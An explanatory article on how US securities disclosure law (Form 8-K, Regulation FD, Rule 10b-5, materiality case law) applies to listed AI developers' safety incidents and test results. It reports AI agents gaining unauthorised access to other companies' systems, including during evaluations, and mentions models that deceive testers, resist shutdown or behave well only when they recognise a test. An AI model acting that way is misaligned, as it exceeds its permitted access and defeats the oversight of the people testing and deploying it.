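# How securities disclosure law governs a listed AI developer's safety incidents and test results

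## Listed AI developers and the disclosure rules that bind them

Securities disclosure law governs what a company must tell investors and when, and whom it may tell first. In the United States it rests mainly on the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the sale of new shares to the public, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which covers later trading and the reports a company must file for as long as its shares trade. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, writes and enforces the detailed rules under both. These rules apply to a company that trains AI models just as they do to a bank or a drug maker.

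A listed developer is a company that builds frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) and whose own or parent's shares trade on an exchange. Until 2026, the listed developers in the US were Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all large technology groups with other big businesses. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed in November.

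Listed AI developers regularly learn things about their models that investors might want to know, including safety incidents and evaluation results. A safety incident is an event in which a model causes or nearly causes harm or acts outside its limits, someone seriously misuses it, or its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leak. Evaluation results are the outcomes of tests of a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. In the summer of 2026 the public learned that AI agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers had hacked other companies, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts.

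### What listing changes

A listed company must report to the public on a fixed schedule, whereas a private company gives its investors the information they negotiated for. Once a year, a listed company files a Form 10-K, with audited accounts, a description of the business and a section on the risks it faces. After each of the first three quarters, it files a shorter Form 10-Q. According to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026), the 10-Q contains auditor-reviewed accounts, management's discussion of the results, legal proceedings, and any material changes in the risk factors. "Material" means, roughly, important to a reasonable investor. The 10-Q is due 40 or 45 days after the quarter ends, depending on the company's size and how long it has been filing.

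Between those reports, a company files Form 8-K when an event of a type on the SEC's list occurs, usually within four business days. Lawyers call the scheduled filings periodic reporting and the event-driven ones current reporting. For both, a listed company must maintain disclosure controls, which are procedures for getting reportable information to the people who decide on disclosure in time for them to act. An AI developer therefore needs a reliable way for its safety team to get this information to its lawyers.

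Once a company is listed, the SEC can also investigate and sue it over a late, missing or false report, and shareholders can sue, often as a class, for losses they blame on misleading statements. Section 11 of the 1933 Act is stricter about the registration statement a company uses to sell new shares. Buyers can sue the company over a material misstatement in it, or the omission of something SEC rules require there, without proving that anyone meant to deceive. SpaceX and Anthropic both sold shares under registration statements in 2026. WGCU reported that Anthropic's included dozens of pages on risks, among them the possibility that people could lose control of AI.

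### Silence as the default

EU and UK law comes close to requiring listed companies to publish important news as soon as they have it. US law does not, and the clearest statement of this comes from a case about a medical company.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had repeatedly warned the diagnostics division of Abbott Laboratories. Abbott filed its annual report on 9 March 1999, and eight days later the FDA sent a letter threatening severe consequences if the company did not comply, according to Caddell's *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories*. Abbott made the dispute public on 29 September, after the markets had closed. Its shares fell more than 6% the next business day, from $40 to $37.50, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories*. Investors sued over the silence and lost because they could not identify a false statement, or a true one that the omission made misleading.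 "We do not have a system of continuous disclosure," the federal appeals court wrote in its 2001 opinion, reproduced by Justia. Companies may withhold both good and bad news unless a specific legal rule requires them to disclose it.

*The Duties to Correct and Update*, by Mendelsohn and Brush, describes a collection of narrower requirements that has grown over time in place of a general duty to disclose. These requirements cover periodic reports, current reports, selective disclosure and insider trading. Stock exchange rules go further on paper. Nasdaq's listing rules call for prompt publication of material information except in unusual circumstances, but courts have generally not let shareholders sue over a breach of exchange rules.

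Justia's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P* (2024) describes a dispute over whether investors can sue for fraud when a company stays silent about something a rule required it to disclose. Investors alleged that Macquarie had concealed how IMO 2020, an international shipping-fuel regulation, would affect a subsidiary. They relied on Item 303 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on the non-financial content of company reports. Item 303 requires management to discuss trends it knows about. An appeals court let the investors sue for fraud on the omission itself, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the fraud rule they had invoked covers half-truths (statements that are literally accurate but mislead because of what they leave out), not pure omissions.

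Powell (2024) explains in *Pure omissions cannot support private securities fraud claims without misleading statements* that investors can still sue when leaving out a matter required by Item 303 turns something the company did say into a half-truth, and that the SEC can still enforce its own rules. If a developer leaves a known safety problem out of a quarterly report that should have covered it, the SEC can act whether or not the company has spoken on the subject. Shareholders can sue if the company has told the public that its safeguards hold, but probably cannot if it has said nothing about them.

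How long a company can lawfully stay silent depends partly on when its next periodic report is due, and the SEC has proposed allowing longer gaps between reports. *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), which the SEC proposed on 5 May, would let a company file one half-year report on a new Form 10-S instead of three quarterly reports. If a large company on a calendar year received bad news in mid-March, a week after its annual report, as Abbott did, its next periodic report would be due around 10 May under the current rules and around 9 August under the proposal. Form 8-K and the fraud rules would not change, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S*. Almazora's *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (2026) reports that professional bodies for investment advisers, financial planners and analysts objected to the change, saying it would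 widen information gaps.

The SEC has not adopted any of these proposals. Mintz's *SEC Proposes Executive And Director Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), dated 17 November, lists the semiannual rule as still pending, and A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), dated 23 November, gives early 2027 as the expected date for final rules. The agency is also reviewing Regulation S-K line by line. It proposed changes to the executive-pay rules on 13 November but has not yet proposed changes to the rules on business, risk and governance, which matter more for AI safety.

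### Three bodies of rules

Form 8-K is the closest the disclosure rules come to a duty to report events immediately. A company must file one only for events on a numbered list, such as the departure of a chief executive or a material cybersecurity incident. No item covers AI safety specifically, but a company may also file voluntarily to report news it thinks investors should have.

Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), adopted in 2000, bars a company from giving material nonpublic information to covered recipients, chiefly brokers, investment advisers and managers, funds, and shareholders likely to trade on it, unless the company also makes the information public. The regulation creates no duty to disclose unless the company shares the information with one of these recipients. The SEC enforces it, and shareholders cannot sue over a breach of Regulation FD alone.

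Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under the 1934 Act, is the general ban on fraud in buying and selling securities. Manatt's *The Bounds of Silence* quotes the part at issue in the Macquarie case, which prohibits untrue statements of material fact and omissions that make other statements misleading. A plaintiff must also show that the defendant had a guilty state of mind, which buyers suing a company under Section 11 do not have to show. Rule 10b-5 is also the main ban on insider trading. Broadly, people who owe a duty of confidence may not trade on material nonpublic information or pass it to others who will. The rule therefore binds individuals, including safety researchers, as well as companies. It also covers securities that do not trade on any exchange.

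### Which developers the rules bind

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT on 19 November 2026, after an offering priced at $83 a share. Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven companies (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC). The shares closed the first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The Tech Portal calculated that the company was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price based on outstanding shares, or about $1.5 trillion including shares it may still have to issue.

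Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote, and a trust elects four of the seven directors, so public shareholders who distrust management's account of safety cannot vote management out. They can read the filings, sell their shares, or sue. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell, but non-founder employees, some of whom see safety findings before anyone else, could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, subject to insider-trading law. The prospectus included results to the end of September, so Anthropic's first periodic report should be its annual report for 2026, due in early 2027. Until then, investors will get any news through Form 8-K or through what the company chooses to publish.

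SpaceX, which bought xAI earlier in 2026, listed on Nasdaq as SPCX on 12 June at $135 a share. The sale raised about $75 billion, or $85.7 billion including the extra shares the underwriters took up. Avcioglu reported in *SpaceX closes 1st trading day up 19%, market cap tops $2.1T* (2026) that the first day's close of $160.95 valued the company at about $2.11 trillion, against $1.77 trillion at the offer price. The price later passed $200, fell to about $108, and was near $135 again by mid-November. The reporting duties fall on SpaceX as the parent, so an incident at xAI has to matter to investors in a company that also launches rockets and runs a satellite network.

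Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are in a similar position. AI is one part of a much larger business at each, and all four have been subject to these rules for years. Google and Amazon also hold stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion each at the offer price.

OpenAI is still private. WXXI News reported in *SpaceX stock lifts off, rising above its IPO price* (2026) that by June the company had filed paperwork with the SEC signalling that it meant to list. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this an "ill-advised moment to go public", as Chen reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't file for IPO this year* (2026). WGCU reported that the postponement came after OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI software, and that California sued the company over the hack in the week of Anthropic's debut.

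Reporting duties begin when the SEC declares a registration statement effective, as it did for Anthropic on 18 November, not when a company files preliminary paperwork. For now OpenAI does not have to file annual reports, quarterly reports or Form 8-K. Regulation FD does not apply to it either, so it may describe a worrying test result to one investor and not to another. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) noted that OpenAI had just raised $11 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Rule 10b-5 does apply to OpenAI, so a misleading statement about safety to those investors could be fraud, just as it could be on Nasdaq. An employee who sells shares privately while knowing undisclosed bad news runs the same kind of risk.

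### Where safety practice meets the rules

Developers pass safety information to outsiders in several ways. With a new model they usually publish a system card, which reports the model's evaluation results and safeguards. They write incident reports, some for the public and some for the authorities. They may let government bodies, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), test a model before release. Some host embedded evaluators, members of outside testing organisations who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. They may also warn rivals about a weakness that the rivals' models probably share. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged competitors to report safety incidents and open them to third-party auditors.

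Much safety information is best shared early and with few people. A government tester needs the model before release if the results are to change anything. A hole in a model's safeguards is less dangerous while only the people fixing it know about it, and a warning to a rival is most useful before attackers find the same hole. But investors who hear news first can trade against those who have not heard it, so securities rules push a company towards telling everyone at once or telling nobody. Disclosure to a chosen few, which is routine in safety work, gets the most scrutiny under these rules.

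Some of an AI developer's rivals may also be its shareholders. Google and Microsoft sell models that compete with Claude, and both bought Anthropic shares in November. If Anthropic warns either company about a flaw, it gives a shareholder information that the public lacks. Neither Regulation FD nor the insider-trading ban applies if that information is immaterial, and a developer can share immaterial information with testers, rivals or shareholders at any time. If the flaw is material, whether the warning is a problem depends on who at the receiving company hears it and on what terms.

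## Judging whether a safety finding matters to investors

A listed developer's executives and lawyers decide whether a finding is material, but they are rarely the people who made it. A red team (staff or contractors who attack a model to expose its weaknesses) may know about a serious result for weeks before the legal department hears of it. The SEC has penalised companies for this kind of communication gap without accusing them of misleading investors.

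### Getting the finding to the people who decide

Rule 13a-15 under the 1934 Act, set out in eCFR's *§ 240.13a-15 Controls and procedures*, requires a company to maintain disclosure controls. The company must design them so that it records, processes, summarises and reports on time the information the SEC's rules require, and so that this information reaches management, including the chief executive and chief financial officer. Those two officers take part in a review of the controls at the end of every quarter, and the company must publish their conclusions under Item 307 of Regulation S-K, which appears in FindLaw's *(Item 307) Disclosure controls and procedures*. A chief executive who vouches for the controls at an AI company is therefore also vouching for the process that gets red-team findings to the legal department.

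The duty to maintain disclosure controls begins when a company registers its shares, so Anthropic already needs working controls. A newly listed company gets more time to set up internal control over financial reporting, the procedures that keep its accounts reliable. Rule 13a-15 requires those only once the company has filed, or was required to file, an annual report for the previous year.

Larger companies usually run the process through a disclosure committee of senior finance, legal and operating staff, who review each report before it goes out and meet at short notice when an incident occurs. The SEC recommended such a committee when it introduced disclosure controls in 2002, but Rule 13a-15 does not mention one.

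A company can respond quickly to an incident and still violate Rule 13a-15. On the morning of 24 May 2019, a journalist told First American Financial, which provides settlement services for property sales, that a flaw in its document-sharing application had exposed more than 800 million images, some of them showing social security numbers. The company issued a press statement that evening and furnished a Form 8-K four days later. But the executives responsible for those statements did not know that the company's own security staff had found the flaw months earlier and had failed to fix it as company policy required. The SEC (2021) charged First American with violating the rule, and the company paid $487,616 without admitting or denying the findings.

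According to the SEC's *Activision Blizzard to Pay $35 Million for Failing to Maintain Disclosure Controls* (2023), the video game company knew between 2018 and 2021 that attracting and keeping staff was a particularly important risk to its business, but had no procedure for collecting and analysing complaints of workplace misconduct from its separate business units. Management therefore could not tell whether there was anything to disclose. The $35 million also settled a charge that Activision's separation agreements broke a whistleblower rule by requiring former employees to notify the company if SEC staff asked them for information. AI companies also have their staff sign confidentiality agreements, and need to check them for the same requirement.

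SEC commissioner Hester Peirce dissented in *The SEC Levels Up* (2023). She pointed out that the rule covers information a company is "required" to disclose, but the SEC's order stretched it to information merely "relevant" to deciding whether disclosure is required. The order never alleged that Activision's warnings to investors about staffing were misleading. Peirce argued that if misconduct complaints must go to the disclosure committee, so must changes in workplace amenities and countless other details.

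Peirce's reading is closer to the words of the rule, but in practice a company cannot know whether a finding requires disclosure until somebody with the authority to decide has looked at it. The SEC has since become less aggressive. In November 2025 it dropped its case against the software company SolarWinds, which many security executives and lawyers had called an overreach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* (2026). Lawyers quoted there still expect the agency to pursue companies that fail to disclose a material incident at all. A penalty like Activision's looks less likely now, but broken controls still matter because they lead to late or wrong disclosure.

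### Findings inside an AI lab

At an AI company, the relevant facts are scattered among internal red teams, researchers who study model behaviour, contractors who build and run tests, government testing bodies and embedded evaluators. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, described four incidents in The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, published just before Anthropic listed. In these incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to third parties' computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations run by an outside partner. Investigations traced the incidents to miscommunication between Anthropic and the partner, and to test environments that had not been properly configured and secured. Organisations that misunderstand each other about a test's setup may also misunderstand who is supposed to report what happened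 in it.

Disclosure controls that suit an AI lab would start with a written list of findings that must go to the disclosure committee, even if the researcher thinks they are unimportant. Contracts with outside testers would name a person to notify and a deadline. The committee would need at least one member who can interpret evaluation results. It would also need a record of old problems that remain unfixed, which First American's executives lacked. The committee should also write down why it judged a finding immaterial, because a regulator may ask long afterwards. Michelle Reed of the law firm Paul Hastings gave Bloomberg Government that advice about cyber incidents.

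There is little sign that anyone independent tests these arrangements. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes internal audit as a team that checks a company's governance and controls and reports directly to the board. It found that outside assurance of frontier AI was largely limited to narrow technical questions, with little evidence that it covered organisational controls. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the written safety commitments of twelve AI companies. On internal audit, seven scored zero, Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, and Anthropic scored 25%. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for having a board committee explicitly responsible for AI safety. These scores cover published promises as of 2025, and a company may do more in practice than it has promised.

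### The proposal for audited safety controls

Zhang proposes rules for critical AI-safety controls similar to those the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 sets for financial reporting. The Act requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting, and many public companies must also have an independent auditor verify it. Under Zhang's proposal, management would oversee the safety controls continuously, outside auditors would assess them regularly, and regulators would scrutinise any material weakness.

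*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) works out the analogy with financial auditing in more detail. A system card takes the place of the financial statements. Safety and security measures, along with records of where a model's computing power came from, take the place of internal controls. The auditor gives an opinion on whether these controls work. The auditor would see confidential material and vouch for the company's public claims, so investors could rely on a safety statement without seeing the dangerous details behind it.

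The same work also treats financial auditing as a warning. Auditors still depend on the clients who pay them, even though the 2002 Act reduced some of their conflicts of interest, and the body that oversees US auditors has repeatedly raised concerns about box-ticking in its inspections. The dependence could be worse in AI, where few organisations can do the work. Zhang reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each plan to put $1 billion into expanding independent AI assessment, which would make Anthropic, itself a developer, one of the biggest funders of its own industry's assessors.

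Auditors would also lack an agreed standard for how well a safeguard must resist attack, whereas accounting has detailed standards for recognising revenue. An audit could still check simpler things, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether bad results reached the board. Those checks would cover much of what went wrong at First American. The proposal would need a new statute or SEC rule, and the SEC is currently looking for disclosure requirements to cut.

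### The test for materiality

Once a finding reaches the committee, the legal test comes from two Supreme Court cases, neither of which concerned safety. In the first, National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries, and the two companies sent shareholders a joint statement asking them to approve a sale of TSC's assets to National. A shareholder, Northway, sued over what the statement left out. The appeals court defined a material fact as one that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important.

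In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a definition of materiality that covered any fact a reasonable shareholder might consider important. The Court reasoned that companies facing liability under that definition would protect themselves by burying shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information". It instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote, even if it would not have changed the vote. Put another way, there must be a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

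The Court's treatment of the facts shows how the total mix works. Northway complained that shareholders had not learned that National's president also chaired TSC's board. But the statement had already disclosed that National owned 34% of the shares and that five of the ten directors were its nominees, so the Court concluded that reasonable minds could differ on whether the extra fact was important. In the same way, an AI company's earlier disclosures affect how much its next safety finding matters to investors.

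The Court treated materiality as a question that usually depends on the facts and belongs to the jury, so a company can seldom get a firm answer in advance. Someone who already knows the outcome may eventually judge its decision about whether to disclose.

The second case, Basic v. Levinson, extended the test to Rule 10b-5 and dealt with events that may never happen. The company Basic publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was in merger talks, although it was talking to Combustion Engineering, which later offered $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued. Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the parties agree on price and structure.

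The Supreme Court refused to draw that line in its 1988 opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, and instead adopted a formula from an earlier appeals court decision. The materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing the probability that it will occur against its anticipated magnitude, "in light of the totality of the company activity". To judge the probability of a merger, the Court suggested looking for signs of interest at the top of the company, such as board resolutions and instructions to bankers. The equivalents at an AI company would be a board discussion about holding back a model, or an order moving engineers from the launch to repairs.

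Basic had also argued that early merger talks need secrecy. The Court answered that the need for secrecy bears on whether a company has a duty to disclose information, but not on whether the information is material. An AI company often has a good reason to keep a weakness quiet while engineers fix it, but that doesn't make the weakness immaterial. If the weakness is material, anyone who trades on it in the meantime is trading on material nonpublic information.

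### Why no single number settles it

AI evaluations often produce thin evidence. A model may do something alarming in four runs out of two hundred, or only once, in a transcript nobody can reproduce. A company might argue that such a result cannot matter to investors until it is statistically significant, meaning unlikely to be due to chance. A drug company made that argument to the Supreme Court in Matrixx v. Siracusano (2011).

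Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that brought in about 70% of its sales. From 1999 on, doctors told the company that patients had lost their sense of smell after using it. By 2003 researchers at one university had seen ten such patients, and by February 2004 nine people had sued. Matrixx forecast revenue growth of 50%, and later of 80%, and called reports of a link "completely unfounded and misleading". According to Pillsbury's *High Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Materiality Test*, it had run no studies of its own to disprove a link. The share price fell sharply after one of the doctors presented the findings on national television.

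The Court unanimously refused to require statistical significance. Doctors and the FDA act on evidence that falls short of it, so reasonable investors may too. A bare report that a patient fell ill after taking a drug is not enough, because people fall ill for many reasons. "Something more" is necessary. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* (2011) quotes the opinion as saying this can come from the "source, content, and context of the reports". In Matrixx's case, several doctors had reported the same serious injury from a product that only eased colds, so customers had an obvious reason to stop buying it.

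For an AI safety finding, the source might be the company's most experienced testers or an anonymous post online. The content might be a rude answer or useful help with a biological weapon, where a single success is alarming. The context includes whatever the company has told the public about that safeguard. Matrixx got into trouble because it had made public statements, and silence might have protected it, as it had Abbott.

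A common rule of thumb in accounting treats an error of less than 5% in a financial statement as immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts 5% as a first step but not as a substitute for a full analysis. It lists circumstances that could make a small error material, such as when the error turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, affects compliance with regulations or a loan agreement, or raises managers' pay. It adds that investors generally would regard deliberate manipulation of earnings as significant, even when the amounts are below the threshold. The bulletin sets out the views of SEC staff on errors in accounts, and the Federal Register version (1999) cautions that it is not definitive guidance for other contexts. Applying its list to safety findings is therefore an analogy, though a natural one, because the bulletin relies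 on the same total-mix test.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listed developer has 4 billion shares trading at $200, so the company is worth $800 billion. It earns $10 billion in revenue a quarter and expects its next flagship model to add $2 billion a quarter. A test then finds a problem that creates a 5% chance that the release will be delayed by one quarter.

If the release slips, the company loses $2 billion of sales, a fifth of one quarter's revenue. If the chance of a delay is 5%, the expected loss is $100 million, or 1% of a quarter's revenue.

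The effect of a delay on share value depends on what else investors would infer from it. If they counted only the lost sales, and the company keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales after costs and tax, the loss would be $0.8 billion. If they also worried that customers would sign with a rival and that the company was falling behind, they might value the whole business 6% lower, a loss of $48 billion.

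| | Lost sales only | Lost sales and lost confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in company value if the release slips | $0.8 billion (0.1%) | $48 billion (6%) |
| Fall per share | $0.20 | $12.00 |
| Expected fall at a 5% chance | $0.01 | $0.60 |
| Expected fall at a 50% chance | $0.10 | $6.00 |

Even on the wider view, a 5% chance means an expected fall of only 60 cents on a $200 share. If the share commonly moves by $4 in a day, the finding looks immaterial on the numbers alone. If a repeat of the test raises the chance to 50%, the expected fall becomes $6 and the case for materiality is strong, so the committee has to judge again after each round of testing. Most of the difference between the columns comes from the guess about lost confidence, for which the company has the least evidence.

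The multiplication is also a simplification. The Supreme Court wrote of balancing probability and magnitude, and a reasonable investor might care more about a one-in-twenty chance of losing $12 than the average of 60 cents suggests. Several other facts could change the answer:

- The company has told investors when the model will ship, or that testing is going well.
- Its growth depends on new models. Anthropic's prospectus stated that new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026).
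- Models already on sale have the same problem, so the remedy might be to withdraw a product.
- The finding puts the company in breach of a safety law, a government contract or a loan agreement.
- A one-quarter delay would make the company miss analysts' forecasts or report a loss.
- Executives' bonuses depend on the release date.
- Somebody inside the company has tried to keep the result quiet.

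### How strong the case is for typical findings

Stolen model weights are usually the strongest case for materiality. Because the theft has already happened, the only uncertainty is the size of the harm. A thief can run the model without paying, strip out its safeguards or sell it to a competitor. The case is weaker if the model is obsolete or the company had already published the weights. Theft through the company's own systems may also fall under the SEC's rule on cybersecurity incidents.

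A likely delay to a flagship model can also be material. Once executives have decided to postpone the model, the delay is nearly certain, so its materiality depends on how much the model matters to the company as a whole. A delay that would matter a great deal at Anthropic might be minor at Alphabet. Even at Alphabet, size is not the only consideration, because Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 treats an error in a small division as more likely to be material if management has presented that division as important to future profits, as large technology groups have done with AI for years.

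It is harder to judge whether crossing a dangerous-capability threshold is material. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, links safety evaluation results to capability thresholds. If a new model crosses one and the stronger safeguards are ready, the company may lose nothing, and investors might even take the result as evidence of a more capable product. If the safeguards are not ready, the company faces a delay, a restricted release or a broken commitment, and those consequences often make a strong case for materiality.

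Deceptive behaviour in a test usually makes a weaker case for materiality than the public reaction suggests, because the legal question is whether a finding significantly changes the total mix of information available to investors. Reuters reported that Anthropic's prospectus had already warned of models that could "resist shutdown" or "conceal or manipulate information", so one more laboratory example adds little. Evidence that a model deceived a paying customer adds more, as does evidence that it behaved well in earlier tests only because it recognised them as tests. The latter undermines results the company may already have published and its reasons for calling the model safe.

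A minor jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to break one of its rules with little harm, is the clearest example of an immaterial finding. Users find them all the time and companies patch them. Publishing each one would produce the avalanche of trivial information the Supreme Court warned about. Minor findings can still be material together, as accounting errors can, which is why Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 tells companies to assess errors both separately and together. A hundred jailbreaks with the same cause may show that a safeguard does not work.

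A developer that learns of a serious flaw in a competitor's system may also hold material information about its own shares. Anthropic warned investors that a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

### Measuring the price reaction

After the news is out, lawyers and economists often try to settle materiality by looking at the share price. *The Two Faces of Materiality* (2013) traces two definitions of materiality to the *Basic* decision. The Court asked what a reasonable investor would consider important, but it also relied on the theory that the price of a widely traded share reflects all public information, including material falsehoods. That theory suggests testing materiality by whether the news moved the price.

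An event study carries out the test in steps. The researcher first uses past data to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. The usual model is

expected return = α + β × market return,

where β measures how strongly the share responds to the market and α is its average return when the market is flat. The researcher then subtracts the expected return from the actual return on the day of the news. What remains is the abnormal return, which the researcher compares with the share's ordinary day-to-day noise.

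Suppose the invented company has a β of 1.5 and an α of zero. On the day it announces a safety incident, the market falls 1% and the share falls 4%. The expected return was −1.5%, so the abnormal return is −2.5%, a loss of $20 billion. If the share's unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 2%, the abnormal fall is only 1.25 standard deviations, short of the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require. The study would show no significant effect, even though the news may have cost shareholders that much. After Matrixx, a company should not treat that result as proof of immateriality.

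Other news on the same day can hide a safety finding's effect on the share price, and a leak can spread the effect over earlier days. The effect is even harder to measure for a newly listed company. Anthropic's shares had traded for less than two weeks when the company announced a delay to training its next model, which is too short a period to estimate their normal movements reliably. The SEC's staff wrote in Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 that market reaction by itself is "too blunt an instrument to be depended on", but that managers who expect a significant reaction must take it into account.

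Even a perfect event study would measure only what shareholders expect to lose. If an AI agent breaks into other companies' systems and causes $5 billion of damage, and the developer expects to pay $100 million in settlements, the direct effect on an $800 billion company is about 0.01% of its value. Lost customers and new regulation may add to that, but the share price won't reflect the rest of the damage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) starts from the mismatch between the people who bear the harm from AI incidents and the companies that build and deploy the systems and are able to prevent it. To compare incidents with the risks companies disclose, the study collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and sorted incidents and the risks in SEC filings into the same 24 types.

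*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) tested whether shares more exposed to news about a type of AI risk earn higher returns, as they should if investors demand compensation for the risk. Of the four types tested, only misinformation had a positive and significant effect in all 30 versions of the test. But the peaks in misinformation news came mainly from coverage of AI policy, such as the passage of the EU AI Act and US executive orders, so investors may have been pricing what governments might do to AI companies more than the harm from misinformation itself.

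### Catastrophic but improbable risks

The dispute over catastrophic risk arises because the formula in Basic sets no minimum probability. A 1% chance that an AI disaster destroys the invented company has an expected cost of 1% of its value, or $2 a share, more than three times that of the 5% chance of a delay. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated a greater than 10% probability that AI could kill humans within the next decade, Reuters reported. Anthropic's October filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, including catastrophic and existential risks, compared with 38 pages at SpaceX. If a company's own lawyers think investors need to read about a risk, the company will be in an awkward position if it later argues that the risk could not matter to them.

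However, lawyers write long warnings because they help protect companies against lawsuits, so a warning's length is weak evidence of what a reasonable investor finds important. In the TSC case, the Supreme Court rejected a test based on what an investor "might" consider important because the word suggested "mere possibility, however unlikely". A shareholder can lose no more than the value of the shares, however many people an AI disaster harms, which limits the magnitude that counts in judging materiality. Selling one AI company's shares would not protect an investor from a catastrophe that affects everyone, and knowing the risk of human extinction would hardly help anyone choose between investments.

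That last argument fails for smaller disasters. A cyberattack or a release of dangerous biological information that people trace to one developer could bankrupt that company while its rivals and the stock market survived. Selling their shares in time could then save investors from large losses.

Both sides also tend to argue about the general risk of AI catastrophe, which is already part of the total mix because investors can read about it in newspapers and in Anthropic's own filings. A new finding that changes the odds is a harder case. If a test raised the estimated chance of ruin from 1% to 3%, the invented company would lose $16 billion in expected value, or $4 a share, by the same arithmetic that made the 5% chance of a delay look trivial.

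Nobody can measure such odds to within a few percentage points. Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, asked in *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) whether the disclosure regime can cope with systems "whose behavior is not fully predictable to those who deploy them". Matrixx helps somewhat, because the Court accepted that investors may reasonably act on evidence that is not statistically significant. Under Basic, a court can examine more concrete evidence, namely how the company's leaders responded to the finding. If a finding leads a board to halt a training run or hold back a finished model, the company will struggle to persuade a jury that a reasonable investor would not have considered it important.

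## Choosing the Form 8-K item and the public channel

No Form 8-K item covers AI safety incidents as such, so a listed developer can conclude that a safety finding is material and still not have to file an 8-K that week. Item 1.05 covers material cybersecurity incidents, which can include theft of model weights but not a worrying capability result or a model that deceives its testers. For those findings, the company's lawyers check whether the finding has led to an event that another item covers. If not, the company can file voluntarily, publish some other way, or wait for the next periodic report.

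### Events that a safety finding can set off

Item 1.01 applies when a company signs or significantly amends a material agreement outside the ordinary course of business. Everyday customer and supplier contracts are exempt unless the business substantially depends on them. AI developers have such contracts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion. If a supplier insisted on new security terms after an incident, the amendment could require a Form 8-K.

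Item 1.02 applies when an agreement of that kind ends early and the loss is material. Talks about ending the agreement do not trigger the item, but a formal notice of termination under the contract does, even if the company disputes it. The company must describe the circumstances of the termination, so if a major customer leaves because an AI agent damaged its systems, the incident becomes public as the reason.

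Item 2.06 covers material impairments, which are write-downs of assets that have lost value. It applies when the board or authorised officers conclude that accounting rules require a material charge, unless they reach that conclusion while preparing the next periodic report and disclose it there on time. AI developers generally record the cost of training a model as a research expense straight away, so withdrawing an unsafe model may leave little to write down. A company that bought another AI developer at a high price has more to write down. Google and Amazon would not normally use Item 2.06 if a safety scandal reduced the value of their Anthropic stakes, because companies generally revalue listed shares every quarter.

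Item 5.02 applies when a director or certain senior officers leave. Those officers are the chief executive, the president, the heads of finance, accounting and operations, and the other "named executive officers", whose pay the company discloses individually. For a departing officer, the company need only report the departure and its date. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the disagreement, file any letter the director wrote about it, and give the director a chance to respond to its account. If a director quit over the release of an unsafe model, the company would therefore have to disclose the dispute publicly within days.

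An ordinary employee's resignation requires no Form 8-K. The people most likely to resign over safety usually fall outside Item 5.02, because the head of a red team or an alignment group is rarely a named officer. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day it listed.

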